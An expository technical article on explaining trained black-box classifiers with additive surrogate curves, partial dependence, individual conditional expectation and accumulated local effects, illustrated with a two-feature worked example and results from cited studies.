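# Explaining a trained black-box classifier with per-feature curves and decision-boundary approximations

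## A trained classifier, its decision boundary and a simpler model that imitates it

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A lender's classifier might sort loan applications by whether the loan is likely to default or be repaid. The model is trained on examples with known outcomes and then runs on new inputs. Many accurate classifiers, such as neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to describe such a model after training. One approach leaves the classifier unchanged, records its outputs on a set of inputs and fits a simpler model to them. The simpler model is often a set of curves, one for each input feature, whose sum approximates the classifier's output.

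### Labels, scores and the boundary between classes

These classifiers mostly work on tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as age, income or blood pressure. With two classes, positive and negative, the simplest output is a label. The label is usually derived from a probability p that the case belongs to the positive class, and the probability from a score. The score is usually the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 gives a log-odds of 0, 0.88 gives about 2, and 0.12 gives about −2. Additive explanations usually work on the score, mainly because log-odds can take any value. A method can therefore add up contributions from many features without getting an impossible result, such as a probability above 1.

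Some classifiers don't output a probability. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, point out that a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, computes a number that can't be read directly as a probability. A company may also expose only the label, so anyone who wants to explain the score must first reconstruct it.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a label. If the threshold is a log-odds of 0, every input with a positive score is labeled positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. With two features it is a line or a curve, and with thirty it is a surface that nobody can draw. The threshold is a policy choice and can change while the model stays the same. A lender who approves loans only when the probability of repayment exceeds 0.8 moves the threshold from 0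 to about 1.39, which moves the boundary but leaves every applicant's score unchanged. A description of the score therefore holds at any threshold, but a description of the boundary has to be redone when the threshold changes. The score can also vary a great deal far from the boundary without changing any label.

### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that a "black box" may be either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary model, whose hidden computation might be quite simple. The difference matters little for the methods here, because they need only query access, meaning the ability to submit an input and read the output. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish transparency,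 which typically assumes full access to a model that people can inspect directly, from explainability, which covers techniques that may have only query access.

An advantage of query access is that the supply of training data for an imitation is in principle unlimited, as Baehrens and colleagues note. Real-world outcomes are scarce and expensive to collect, but a classifier will label as many inputs as it is sent. However, an invented input may be an off-data input, a combination of feature values that real cases almost never show, and the classifier will still return a number for it.

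Instead of explaining a model afterwards, one can train a readable model from the start. Vidal and Ferry list decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and generalized additive models as examples. They also stress that for many prediction tasks, many different models reach nearly the same accuracy, which Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, so a readable model may exist that loses no accuracy. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions the readable model should replace the black box, partly because an explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original redundant, so any explanation of a real black box must be wrong somewhere. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong. It could be wrong on one input in a million or on one in ten, as in her own example of a surrogate with 90% agreement. Her advice also does little for a person facing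 a classifier that someone else owns and already uses, who can only query it or go without an explanation.

### A second model that imitates the first

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to, or built from, a classifier's outputs to explain it. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) describe the standard approach, in which an opaque neural network labels the data and a transparent decision tree is trained on those labels instead of the true outcomes. They warn that the tree is still a separate model from the network. Anyone who reads the tree needs to know how well it matches the network.

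Label agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate tree and the classifier assign the same class, while accuracy compares a model's predictions with real outcomes. Craven and Shavlik measured both on held-out cases from four data sets in their mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. For comparison, they also trained ordinary decision trees directly on the true outcomes, using the standard C4.5 algorithm.

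| Data set | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of a C4.5 tree trained on true outcomes | Accuracy of the tree extracted from the network | Label agreement of the extracted tree with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

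The promoter row is the instructive one. The extracted tree matched the truth on 87.6% of cases and the network on only 85.7%, so it was a better predictor than it was an imitation. A reader who saw only its accuracy would have thought well of it as an explanation and would have been misled about one case in seven. (The heart and promoter sets held 303 and 468 cases, so small differences between these figures mean little.)

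Label agreement can miss errors in a surrogate's probabilities. With a threshold of 0, a surrogate whose score is always double the classifier's agrees on every label but gets almost every probability wrong. Score fidelity, which is how close the surrogate's scores are to the classifier's on unseen inputs, reveals this error. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) and similar reviews treat such output comparisons as a common way to test a surrogate, and *Unifying VXAI* mentions accuracy, squared error and correlation among the measures.

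A surrogate can approximate the whole model or only its behaviour near one case. Baehrens and colleagues show why the two can give different explanations, using a classifier that separates one species of iris, versicolor, from two others. It classifies a setosa flower as not versicolor because its petals are smaller, and a virginica flower because its petals are larger. Each flower has a simple explanation, but a single importance score for petal size, computed over all flowers, would hide that the reason reverses. A curve of the predicted probability of "not versicolor" against petal size could still show the reversal, because it would be high at both ends and low in the middle.

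Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that a feature can matter for the model overall and be irrelevant near a given case, or the other way round. They add that global faithfulness would imply local faithfulness, which is true only if the surrogate matches the classifier perfectly. A surrogate that agrees with the classifier on 95% of all inputs can be wrong throughout the small region that contains an applicant who has asked for an explanation.

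### Feature curves, interactions and dependent features

An additive surrogate is a constant plus one function per feature. For features x1 to xp its score is

F̂(x) = h0 + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + … + hp(xp).

Each function hi is a feature curve, which plots one feature's contribution to the score against that feature's value. People usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the data and use h0 for the overall level. Otherwise, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another would change the plots but not the model.

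In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) contrast the curve, which they call a feature shape, with an attribution, a single number that an explanation method assigns to a feature. For example, an applicant's income might have an attribution of +0.4 on the score. The curve gives the contribution to the score at every income, and the attribution for one applicant is the height of the curve at that applicant's income.

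An interaction is a property of the model in which the effect of one feature on the score depends on the value of another. For example, a dose of a drug might raise the predicted risk in old patients and lower it in young ones. Interaction is different from feature dependence, a property of the data in which features vary together, as height and weight do. A model can contain strong interactions between statistically unrelated features, and a purely additive model, which has no interactions, can use closely related features.

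When features are statistically dependent, a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs using the wrong feature. Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, most of which use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Race correlates with both in the data, so a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule about race. The rule would summarize the model's predictions decently but misdescribe how the model computes them.

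### A classifier with two features

A classifier that fits on one line makes a good test case, since anyone can hold an explanation of it against the formula. The running example has the log-odds

F(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2,

with a threshold of 0. Both features take values between −1 and 1, every value is equally likely, and knowing one feature gives no information about the other. The term 2·x1 belongs to x1 alone. The term 3·x1·x2 is an interaction, and x2 enters the score only through it. So the example has an interaction and no feature dependence.

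The decision boundary, where the score is zero, consists of two straight lines on a square with x1 running from left to right and x2 from bottom to top. The vertical line x1 = 0 passes through the middle of the square, and the horizontal line x2 = −2/3 lies not far above the bottom edge. Together they divide the square into four rectangles. The score is positive in the upper right and lower left rectangles and negative in the other two. Raising x1 increases the score when x2 is above −2/3, decreases it when x2 is below −2/3, and has no effect when x2 equals −2/3.

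Someone with only query access would see none of this, just a number for each pair of values submitted.

### Where the idea came from

The additive form predates efforts to explain black boxes. In *Generalized Additive Models*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) started from logistic regression, which writes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, and replaced each weighted feature with a smooth function estimated from the data. They fitted these functions to real outcomes, so the curves were the model itself and did not approximate another one.

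The practice of imitating a classifier by querying it came from research on neural networks. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN grows a decision tree from a trained network's labels. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, where each branch holds only a few cases. TREPAN generates more by drawing random inputs that satisfy the conditions along the branch and querying the network for their labels. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before each split and stopped at 15 internal nodes to keep the tree legible. It drew each feature from that feature's own distribution, so it could well have produced inputs unlike the real data wherever features depended on one another.

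*Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows a model's output as one feature varies, averaged over the other features. Friedman noted that it works for any prediction method, including neural networks. He wrote that a collection of such plots can seldom give a comprehensive picture, but often yields useful clues, especially when the model contains few complicated interactions.

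Meanwhile, other researchers trained models on the outputs of larger models to save memory and computing time. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to compress ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers into models small and fast enough for hand-held devices and hearing aids. The compressed models didn't need to be interpretable. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues returned to using imitation for explanation with LIME, which samples inputs around one case, weights them by closeness to it and fits a linear model with few features there. Two years later, Tan and colleagues combined the two approaches by using the teacher-student training of model compression to fit the curves of an additive student model to a neural network's log-odds.

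### Readable because simple

All of these methods trade faithfulness against readability, and several generations of techniques have not removed the tradeoff. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that finding explanations of complex models that are both globally faithful and readable was a challenge. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) frames surrogate design as a compromise between faithfulness on the inputs of interest and a penalty for complexity, and observes that high-fidelity surrogates often grow until they are no longer readable. Yuan and colleagues describe the same problem in decision trees, which have to become so deep to match a complex model that they defeat the purpose of using a tree.

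Additive surrogates avoid this kind of growth, since ten features give ten curves however complicated the classifier is. A person can take in a handful of simple curves, but they may not capture a complicated decision boundary. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a single global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes. The running example has two regimes, one on each side of the line x2 = −2/3, and x1 has opposite effects in them. A curve for x1 has only one height at each value of x1, so it cannot follow both.

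## Fitting one curve per feature to the classifier's outputs

No set of curves can reproduce every score of a classifier with interactions, but finding the closest set is an ordinary regression problem, with the classifier's score as the outcome to predict. Tan, Hooker and colleagues call this distillation. According to the revised version of their paper, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), nobody had tried it with additive models before.

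### From queries to curves

The procedure doesn't use true outcomes, so its inputs can be the classifier's own training cases or new, unlabeled cases. Each input requires one query to the classifier. If the classifier returns a probability, the procedure converts it to log-odds. Most neural network classifiers already compute the log-odds in their last layer, where it is usually called the logit.

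The fit then looks for the constant and the curves that minimize the mean squared difference between the classifier's score and the surrogate's, over all T queried inputs:

(1/T) · Σ [F(x) − h0 − h1(x1) − … − hp(xp)]²

All the curves in this sum are fitted together, so each can adjust to the others. Each curve is then shifted to average zero over the queried inputs, which makes h0 the mean score. Finally, each feature's curve is plotted separately. If a curve has height 0.7 at some feature value, that value roughly doubles the odds of the positive class in the surrogate, compared with a value where the curve is at zero.

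When the features are independent, the best height for x1's curve at a given value is the average score over all inputs with that value, minus the overall mean. In the running example, the score at x1 = 0.5 is 1 + 1.5·x2, which averages 1 because x2 averages zero. The same calculation at other values gives the line 2·x1. For x2, averaging x1·(2 + 3·x2) over x1 gives zero at every value of x2. The fitted surrogate is therefore 2·x1 plus a flat curve for x2, even though x2 determines whether increasing x1 raises or lowers the score.

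Tan and colleagues saw the same effect when they added the product x1·x2 to a synthetic function and trained a network on it. The product did not change the curve for x2. They also added |x3| raised to the power 2|x4|, which does not average to zero over x3. Its average is 1/(2|x4| + 1), which peaks at x4 = 0, and the curve for x4 showed that peak.

### Boosted trees and penalized splines

The least-squares formula doesn't restrict the form of the curves, so a curve could take a separate height at every value in the data. Tan and colleagues tried two kinds of curve.

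The first kind consists of many small decision trees, fitted by cyclic gradient boosting. All curves start flat. The algorithm computes the residuals, the part of each score that the surrogate doesn't yet reproduce, and grows a small tree that predicts them using only the first feature. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the first curve, recomputes the residuals and does the same for the second feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle many times. A tree that splits on one feature is a step function of that feature, so the trees grown on it add up to a curve with many small steps. Individual trees change a lot when the data change a little, so the usual practice is bagging, which repeats the fit on resampled versions of the data and averages the results. Models built this way from real outcomes are now called explainable boosting machines, and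 the revised version uses the InterpretML package, which implements them.

The other kind, a cubic regression spline, joins pieces of cubic polynomials into one smooth curve. The fitting criterion penalizes wiggliness so that the curve doesn't fit noise in the sample. The penalty's weight controls how smooth the curve is, and cross-validation selects the weight that gives the best predictions on held-out inputs. Tan and colleagues fitted these splines with the R package mgcv.

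The choice between trees and splines rarely mattered in the experiments. Trees follow abrupt jumps better than splines, which round them off, but trees are more jagged where there are few data points. The choice would matter for a classifier with hard cut-offs, such as one that treats applicants under 21 differently, because a spline would spread the cut-off over several years of age.

### Labels, probabilities or log-odds

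A classifier has up to three outputs to fit, and they produce different curves. In the running example, labels are coded +1 or −1. For positive x1, the label is +1 whenever x2 exceeds −2/3, which happens in five cases out of six. The average label is therefore 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 for every positive x1 and −2/3 for every negative one. A fit to labels gives a step from −2/3 to +2/3 at x1 = 0. A fit to probabilities gives a curve that climbs steeply at first and then levels off.

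| Value of x1 | Height, fit to log-odds | Height, fit to probability | Height, fit to ±1 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Negative values of x1 mirror these heights, and the curve for x2 is flat in all three fits. The label fit locates the jump at x1 = 0 but gives inputs just past the jump the same height as inputs at the far edge. It also holds for a single threshold, but it is the only fit available to someone who can query just the labels.

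A classifier can be additive in log-odds but not in probability. This is a drawback of fitting the curves to probabilities, even though people understand them better than log-odds. Suppose each of two features contributes either 0 or 2 to the log-odds, and all four combinations are equally common. The probability is 0.50 when both contribute 0, 0.88 when one contributes 2, and 0.98 when both do. The first contribution of 2 raises the probability by 0.38 and the second by only 0.10, because the probability is already close to 1. The two features therefore interact in probability, although the classifier only adds their contributions to the log-odds. An additive surrogate fitted to these four probabilities by least squares predicts a probability of 1.05 when both features contribute 2.

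When the curves are fitted to log-odds, squared error gives the difference between 6 and 8 the same weight as the difference between 0 and 2, even though the first pair corresponds to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.9997 and the second to 0.50 and 0.88. If a classifier is extremely confident about many inputs, the fit can bend the curves to match differences that don't affect any decision. Rounding adds to the problem, because a service that reports probabilities to two decimals turns everything above 0.995 into 1.00, which has no finite log-odds.

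On balance, the log-odds fit is the right default when the aim is to describe the model. It can also show things that can't be seen in the labels. Tan and colleagues plotted a network's curves at successive stages of training on medical data. They found that much of the overfitting was overconfidence, rather than the bumpier curves they had expected. The log-odds grew further from zero than was good for the network's predictions, which can happen without changing any label.

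### The inputs that go into the fit

The fitted curves are averages over the queried inputs, so they change when the inputs change, even if the classifier stays the same. In the running example, with independent features, the slope of the x1 curve is 2 plus three times the average of x2 among the queries, and the slope of the x2 curve is three times the average of x1.

| Range of x1 queried | Range of x2 queried | Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 |
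|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2·x1 | flat |
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 3.5·x1 | flat |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to −1/3 | flat | flat |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2·x1 − 1 | 1.5·x2 |

The third row is worrying because both curves are flat, even though the score on those inputs moves by up to 1 in either direction as x1 goes from 0 to 1. A reader would conclude that neither feature affects the score there.

All four rows are correct least-squares solutions to different problems. An auditor who queries a credit model with applicants from one region gets curves for that region, and a colleague using another region's applicants may get visibly different ones. The natural inputs are therefore real cases from the population the explanation is meant for. Drawing each feature at random from its own range is easier, but the curves then partly describe how the classifier treats inputs unlike the real data. Extra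 queries are easy to run, so it is worth fitting the curves on two plausible sets of inputs and comparing the results.

### Features that move together

Feature dependence causes a second problem. The data may determine the sum of the curves but not the individual curves. Suppose that in the running example's data x2 always equals x1, so the score is 2·x1 + 3·x1². A surrogate can reproduce this score exactly with a constant of 1, the curve 2·x1 + 3·x1² − 1 for x1, and a flat curve for x2. Giving the whole curve to x2 or half to each feature works equally well. The three surrogates agree on every input in the data, but at the off-data input x1 = 1, x2 = −1 they return 5, 1 and 3, while the classifier's score is −1.

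Real data seldom contain an exact copy of a feature, so a single best fit usually exists. But when two features are nearly identical, a slightly different sample can shift much of the height from one curve to the other while hardly changing the error. How the height is divided then depends on the fitting procedure. Suppose two identical features are next to each other in the boosting cycle and each step corrects a tenth of the remaining residual. The first feature removes 10% of the residual and the second removes 10% of the remaining 90%, so their curves share the height in a ratio of 10 to 9. If each step corrected the whole residual, the first feature would take all the height. Neither division is evidence of which feature the classifier uses.

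An experiment in the revised version shows the effect on bicycle rental data, in which temperature and "feeling" temperature have a correlation of 0.988. The researchers doubled the rentals in every record with a temperature between 15 and 18, left the feeling temperature unchanged, retrained the network and fitted new curves. A bump appeared in the curves of both features. When they altered the rentals in a band of humidity, which has a correlation of at most 0.346 with any other feature, the humidity curve showed the change in that band.

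They count the extra bump as a distortion, since ideally only the curve for temperature would have changed. But the network also trained on two nearly identical columns and may have come to rely on both, in which case two bumps describe it accurately. Checking this would require querying the network with temperature changed and feeling temperature held fixed, and those inputs are off-data.

### How close the fitted curves came in 2018

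Tan and colleagues tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of 512 units each. Deeper networks fitted the training data better but did worse on validation data. They used five data sets: Bikeshare (hourly bicycle rentals), Loan (risk scores from an online lender), Magic (telescope signals), Pneumonia (patient records) and FICO (credit applications). The data sets had from about 9,900 to 42,500 rows and from 10 to 46 features.

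For comparison, the researchers also computed partial dependence and made curves from two kinds of attributions. SHAP splits each prediction into per-feature attributions, and they averaged these at each feature value to get a curve. They did the same with attributions computed from the network's gradients. The table gives each method's score fidelity as root mean square error, so lower is better. The unit is log-odds for the last three data sets.

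| Source of the curves | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, boosted trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fitted, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| SHAP, averaged | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradients, averaged | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The fitted curves have the lowest error on every dataset, as expected, since they are the only ones chosen to minimize it. The size of the margin is more informative, and it varies by dataset. On Magic, partial dependence has nearly twice the error of the fitted curves. The two methods would give the same curves, apart from sampling error, if the features were independent, so a gap that wide suggests strong dependence among the Magic features. On FICO, the methods have almost the same error. Many of the FICO curves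 are close to straight lines, and in the revised version even a sparse linear surrogate predicted the FICO outcomes about as well as the network did.

The best of the five sets of curves can still fit the network poorly. The Magic curves were a rough imitation, because their error of 1.75 in log-odds is enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.85. An error of 0.14 moves it only to 0.53. On Bikeshare, all the methods did about equally badly, and the fitted curves had an error of 0.98 in predicting rentals, compared with 0.38 for the network itself. The revised version reports that letting the surrogate use pairs of features cut its error to 0.60.

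Even if a surrogate has good fidelity, its curves could come from patterns in the data that the classifier never picked up. To check, Tan and colleagues generated data from a known sum of eight curves. In the revised version, an additive model trained directly on the outcomes recovered the formula almost perfectly, with an error of 0.02. The large network's error was 0.14, and the curves fitted to that network missed some of the formula's sharper features. A small network with eight hidden units had an error of 0.46, and its curves were visibly further off. The curves reproduced the networks' mistakes, as an explanation of the networks should. The early version also uses the curves to predict where the large network would fail. The network's error was 0.17 on inputs where its curves departed from the formula, against 0.14 overall, a small difference in the expected direction.

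The pneumonia test is more striking. Doctors often divide a continuous measurement into ranges such as normal, mild and severe. The researchers trained one network on features that experts had binned this way, then fitted curves to its outputs using the original, unbinned values. The curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate jumped at the experts' cut-offs. The surrogate's inputs didn't mark those cut-offs, so the information could only have come from the network's outputs. The cut-offs were known in advance and the paper plots only two features, but the result is good evidence that this kind of fit can expose a hidden rule.

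The researchers used the curves to look for faults in the network trained on the FICO data. Under credit scoring rules, certain features should push the score in only one direction, and the data set's sponsors had listed 16 of them. Fifteen of the curves met this requirement, but the curve for months since the most recent trade opened rose where it should have fallen. The researchers then queried the network directly, setting that feature to different values in every record, and the prediction rose with it in 70% of records. The curve was therefore right about most applicants but didn't show that the other 30% followed a different pattern.

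The revised version includes a test of whether people can read such curves. Fifty people with some training in machine learning answered questions about the Bikeshare network, each using one type of explanation. Of these, 24 saw either five curves or a decision tree of depth four. Among those with curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly and three quarters described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, while nobody with a tree did either. When the explanations covered only two features, everyone with a tree could work out how a change in temperature would change the prediction, but only 14% of those with curves could. Each group had about a dozen people or fewer, so only the largest differences deserve any weight. Still, it seems plausible that curves are good for seeing patterns and poor for reading off exact numbers.

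### Turning curves into short code

A boosted curve may have hundreds of tiny steps, and a reader of the plot will mentally smooth them without knowing whether they matter. In *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (2021), Ravina, Sterling and colleagues at Google replace each curve with a few straight segments and write the result as source code. A short list of control points defines each new curve. The value follows a straight line between neighboring points and stays constant beyond the first and last.

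Their program, pwlfit, fits one curve at a time. It evaluates the original curve on the data and by default picks up to 100 candidate positions for the control points, spread evenly through the data. Linear least squares gives the best heights for any set of positions, so the program searches only over positions. It adds positions one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, until it has enough for the requested number of segments. Then it removes each position in turn and replaces it with the best available candidate, stopping after ten passes or when nothing changes. It can also fit along a logarithmic scale or force a curve to rise or fall throughout.

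In one of their examples, a model predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend, using the COMPAS data that ProPublica journalists collected. The curves are simple enough for a reader to add up their values on paper. The curve for age has three points: 3.13 at age 18, 0.59 at 21, and −0.72 at 46 and above. The curve for prior offences also has three: −0.84 for none, −0.45 for one and 2.15 for 38.

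Ravina and colleagues started from additive models trained on real outcomes, so no black box is involved. For a black box, the code would approximate an additive model that itself approximates the black box. Their results help show which of these two steps would lose more, because they compare a forest that allows interactions, an additive forest, and the five-segment code made from the additive forest.

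| Data set and measure | Forest with interactions | Additive forest | Five-segment code |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, AUC (higher is better) | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.743 |
| FICO, error in predicted risk score (lower is better) | 3.128 | 3.495 | 3.494 |
| MSLR-WEB30K web search, ranking quality (higher is better) | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.441 |
| Chrome Web Store, ranking quality (higher is better) | 0.461 | 0.460 | 0.454 |

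On FICO and the search data, nearly all the loss comes from dropping interactions between features, and shortening the curves adds almost none. Training the short curves directly on the search data gave a lower ranking quality, 0.405, which is a reason to fit flexible curves first and simplify them afterwards.

The exception is the Chrome Web Store, where two erratic curves accounted for about half of the loss. Ravina and colleagues argue that no human could have interpreted the lost behaviour, so the failure reveals something about the original model. This is a fair defence for a model that somebody is about to deploy, but an explanation of someone else's classifier has to show how that classifier behaves. If the classifier responds erratically to a feature, this affects the people it scores, and a clean line would hide it. Forcing curves to be monotone has the same drawback. It raised the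 FICO error from 3.494 to 3.693, and it could have erased the one feature that moved the wrong way in the network that Tan and colleagues studied.

Users may also want to edit readable code. The Google team suggests that a user might cap the contribution of prior offences for policy reasons. If the code is a surrogate, such an edit changes the explanation but not the classifier.

### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

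Recent work often uses the word distillation more loosely. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained on many tables that predicts outcomes in a new table from example rows, without further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) queries one such model, TabPFN, to find which features interact, then fits an explainable boosting machine with those interactions to the real outcomes. Across 79 small data sets, choosing interactions this way generally led to better predictions than the standard heuristic did. But only the list of interactions comes from TabPFN. The curves are fitted to the data, so they don't show how TabPFN reaches a prediction. Explaining that would require fitting them to TabPFN's scores instead.

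*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) gives the foundation model more influence. It fits a separate sparse linear model for each new case, because a single linear model can't match a flexible one when the outcome depends on the features in a highly nonlinear way. The foundation model counts for more where similar cases are scarce. This produces a list of weights for each case, not a curve over a feature's whole range.

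Two other papers distil neural networks into models that people can inspect. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies image classifiers that first predict concepts a person could name and then a class. It replaces the second stage with a sum of small decision trees, using 30 trees on two sets of bird photographs. A more complex original is likely to need more and deeper trees. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses explainable boosting machines to control wind farms. It first trains the most accurate version, then lets an expert remove or add terms at some loss of accuracy, because a transparent model can still contain effects that make no sense to them. This is sensible for a controller that will run a wind farm, but when the aim is to explain an existing classifier, the terms an expert would remove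 as implausible are the ones most worth reporting.

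## Curves made by averaging the classifier's predictions

An analyst can make a feature curve without fitting a regression or any other model, by changing one feature in a set of real cases, querying the classifier again and averaging the results. Partial dependence, individual conditional expectation and accumulated local effects all work this way. Each feature's curve is calculated separately, so it can't shift to make up for what another curve misses, as it can when the curves are fitted together.

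### Partial dependence

Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in *Greedy Function Approximation*, is the classifier's average score when feature j takes the value v in every case and all other features keep their observed values:

PDj(v) = (1/n) · Σ F(v, r(i))

Here r(i) is case i without feature j, and the sum is over the n cases in the sample. To draw the curve, the analyst picks a grid of values for feature j. For each grid value, they set feature j to that value in every row, query the classifier on all n rows and average the scores. The feature curve is the line through these averages, shifted so that its mean over the data is zero.

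With n cases and a grid of G values, each feature's curve takes G·n queries. For 50 grid values, 10,000 cases and ten features, that is five million queries. Using a random sample of the cases reduces the number, and algorithms such as *Woodelf++* (2026) speed up the calculation for ensembles of decision trees.

At each value of a feature, partial dependence averages the classifier's scores over the other features' values. *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions* (2025) describes the other features as "held at their average levels", a common description that refers to a different calculation. Suppose the score is x1·x2², with x2 uniform between −1 and 1. Partial dependence gives x1/3, because x2² averages 1/3, while fixing x2 at its average of 0 gives a flat line for x1.

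In the running example, the partial dependence curves are 2·x1 and a flat line for x2, the same as the regression produced. They have to match when the features are independent, because summed partial dependence is then the best additive summary of a model, as Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*.

### One line per case

The flat line for x2 is a correct average but describes the classifier's behavior poorly. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting the scores before averaging them. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) draws one line per case, F(v, r(i)) against v, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. ICE therefore needs no queries beyond those for partial dependence.

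In the running example, each case's ICE line for x1 is straight, with slope 2 + 3·x2. The slopes range from −1, when x2 is −1, to 5, when x2 is 1. One line in six slopes downward, but the average slope of 2 does not show this. The ICE lines for x2 have slope 3·x1, so their slopes range from −3 to 3 and average to exactly zero.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated a similar cancellation. The outcome fell by 5 per unit of X2 in half the cases and rose by 5 in the other half, depending on the sign of X3. They fitted boosted trees to 1,000 such cases. The partial dependence curve for X2 was nearly flat, while the ICE lines formed a clear cross.

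They also modeled median home prices in Boston census tracts with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but some lines rose and others fell. When they colored the lines by the number of rooms, they saw that predicted prices rose with age in tracts where homes had many rooms and fell with age where they had few.

Lines that start at very different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also offer a centered version, which subtracts from each line its value at one chosen point, usually the feature's minimum. In the Boston data, the centered lines differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Another version plots each line's slope. If the feature has no interactions, all the lines are parallel and the slopes fall on a single curve. In the running example, the slopes have a standard deviation of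 1.73 for both features, so the slope plot for x2 shows an interaction even though its average curve is flat. Goldstein and colleagues point out that partial dependence alone can never establish that a model is additive.

ICE draws one line per case, usually for a random selection of cases, and gives no single height for a given feature value. It shows that the feature interacts with another but not which one, so the analyst has to guess the other feature and color the lines by it. ICE is best used as a check on an averaged curve.

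### Partial dependence when the features move together

In the earlier data where x2 always equals x1, the score is 2·x1 + 3·x1², which averages 1. The partial dependence curves don't change, because the method still pairs each value of x1 with every observed value of x2. The curves and the mean score add up to 1 + 2·x1.

That surrogate misses the entire curved term. The variance of the scores on the data is 4/3 from the straight part plus 4/5 from the curved part, and the surrogate reproduces only the 4/3, so its R² is 0.625. A joint regression would have reached an R² of 1 on the same data. At x1 = 1, for example, partial dependence averages scores from −1 to 5 and returns 2, but the only real case with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1 and a score of 5.

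A natural fix is to average only over cases whose own x1 is close to v. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls the result a marginal plot and rejects it as a way to show one feature's effect. In this example it gives 2·x1 + 3·x1² for x1 and the same curve for x2, so adding the two curves counts everything twice. The curve for x1 includes the effects of other features that vary with x1, a problem known in regression as omitted variable bias.

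### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, which he later published with Jingyu Zhu, averages changes in the score over nearby cases and then adds them up. The procedure divides the range of feature j into K intervals with ends z(0), z(1), …, z(K), usually so that each holds the same number of cases. For every case in interval k, it queries the classifier twice, with feature j moved to the upper end of the interval and to the lower end, and takes the difference. All other features keep that case's values. The average difference in the interval is one step of the curve, and the steps accumulate from left to right:

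ALEj(v) = Σ (1/n(k)) · Σ [F(z(k), r(i)) − F(z(k−1), r(i))]

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, and the inner sum over the n(k) cases in interval k. The curve is then shifted to average zero.

The table shows this calculation for the running example, with x2 equal to x1 and four intervals. In the last interval, x2 averages 0.75, so moving x1 from 0.5 to 1 raises the score by 0.5·(2 + 3·0.75) = 2.125 on average.

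| Interval | Step in the curve for x1 | Step in the curve for x2 | Sum of the steps | Change in the score on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.125 | −1.125 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.125 | 1.125 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

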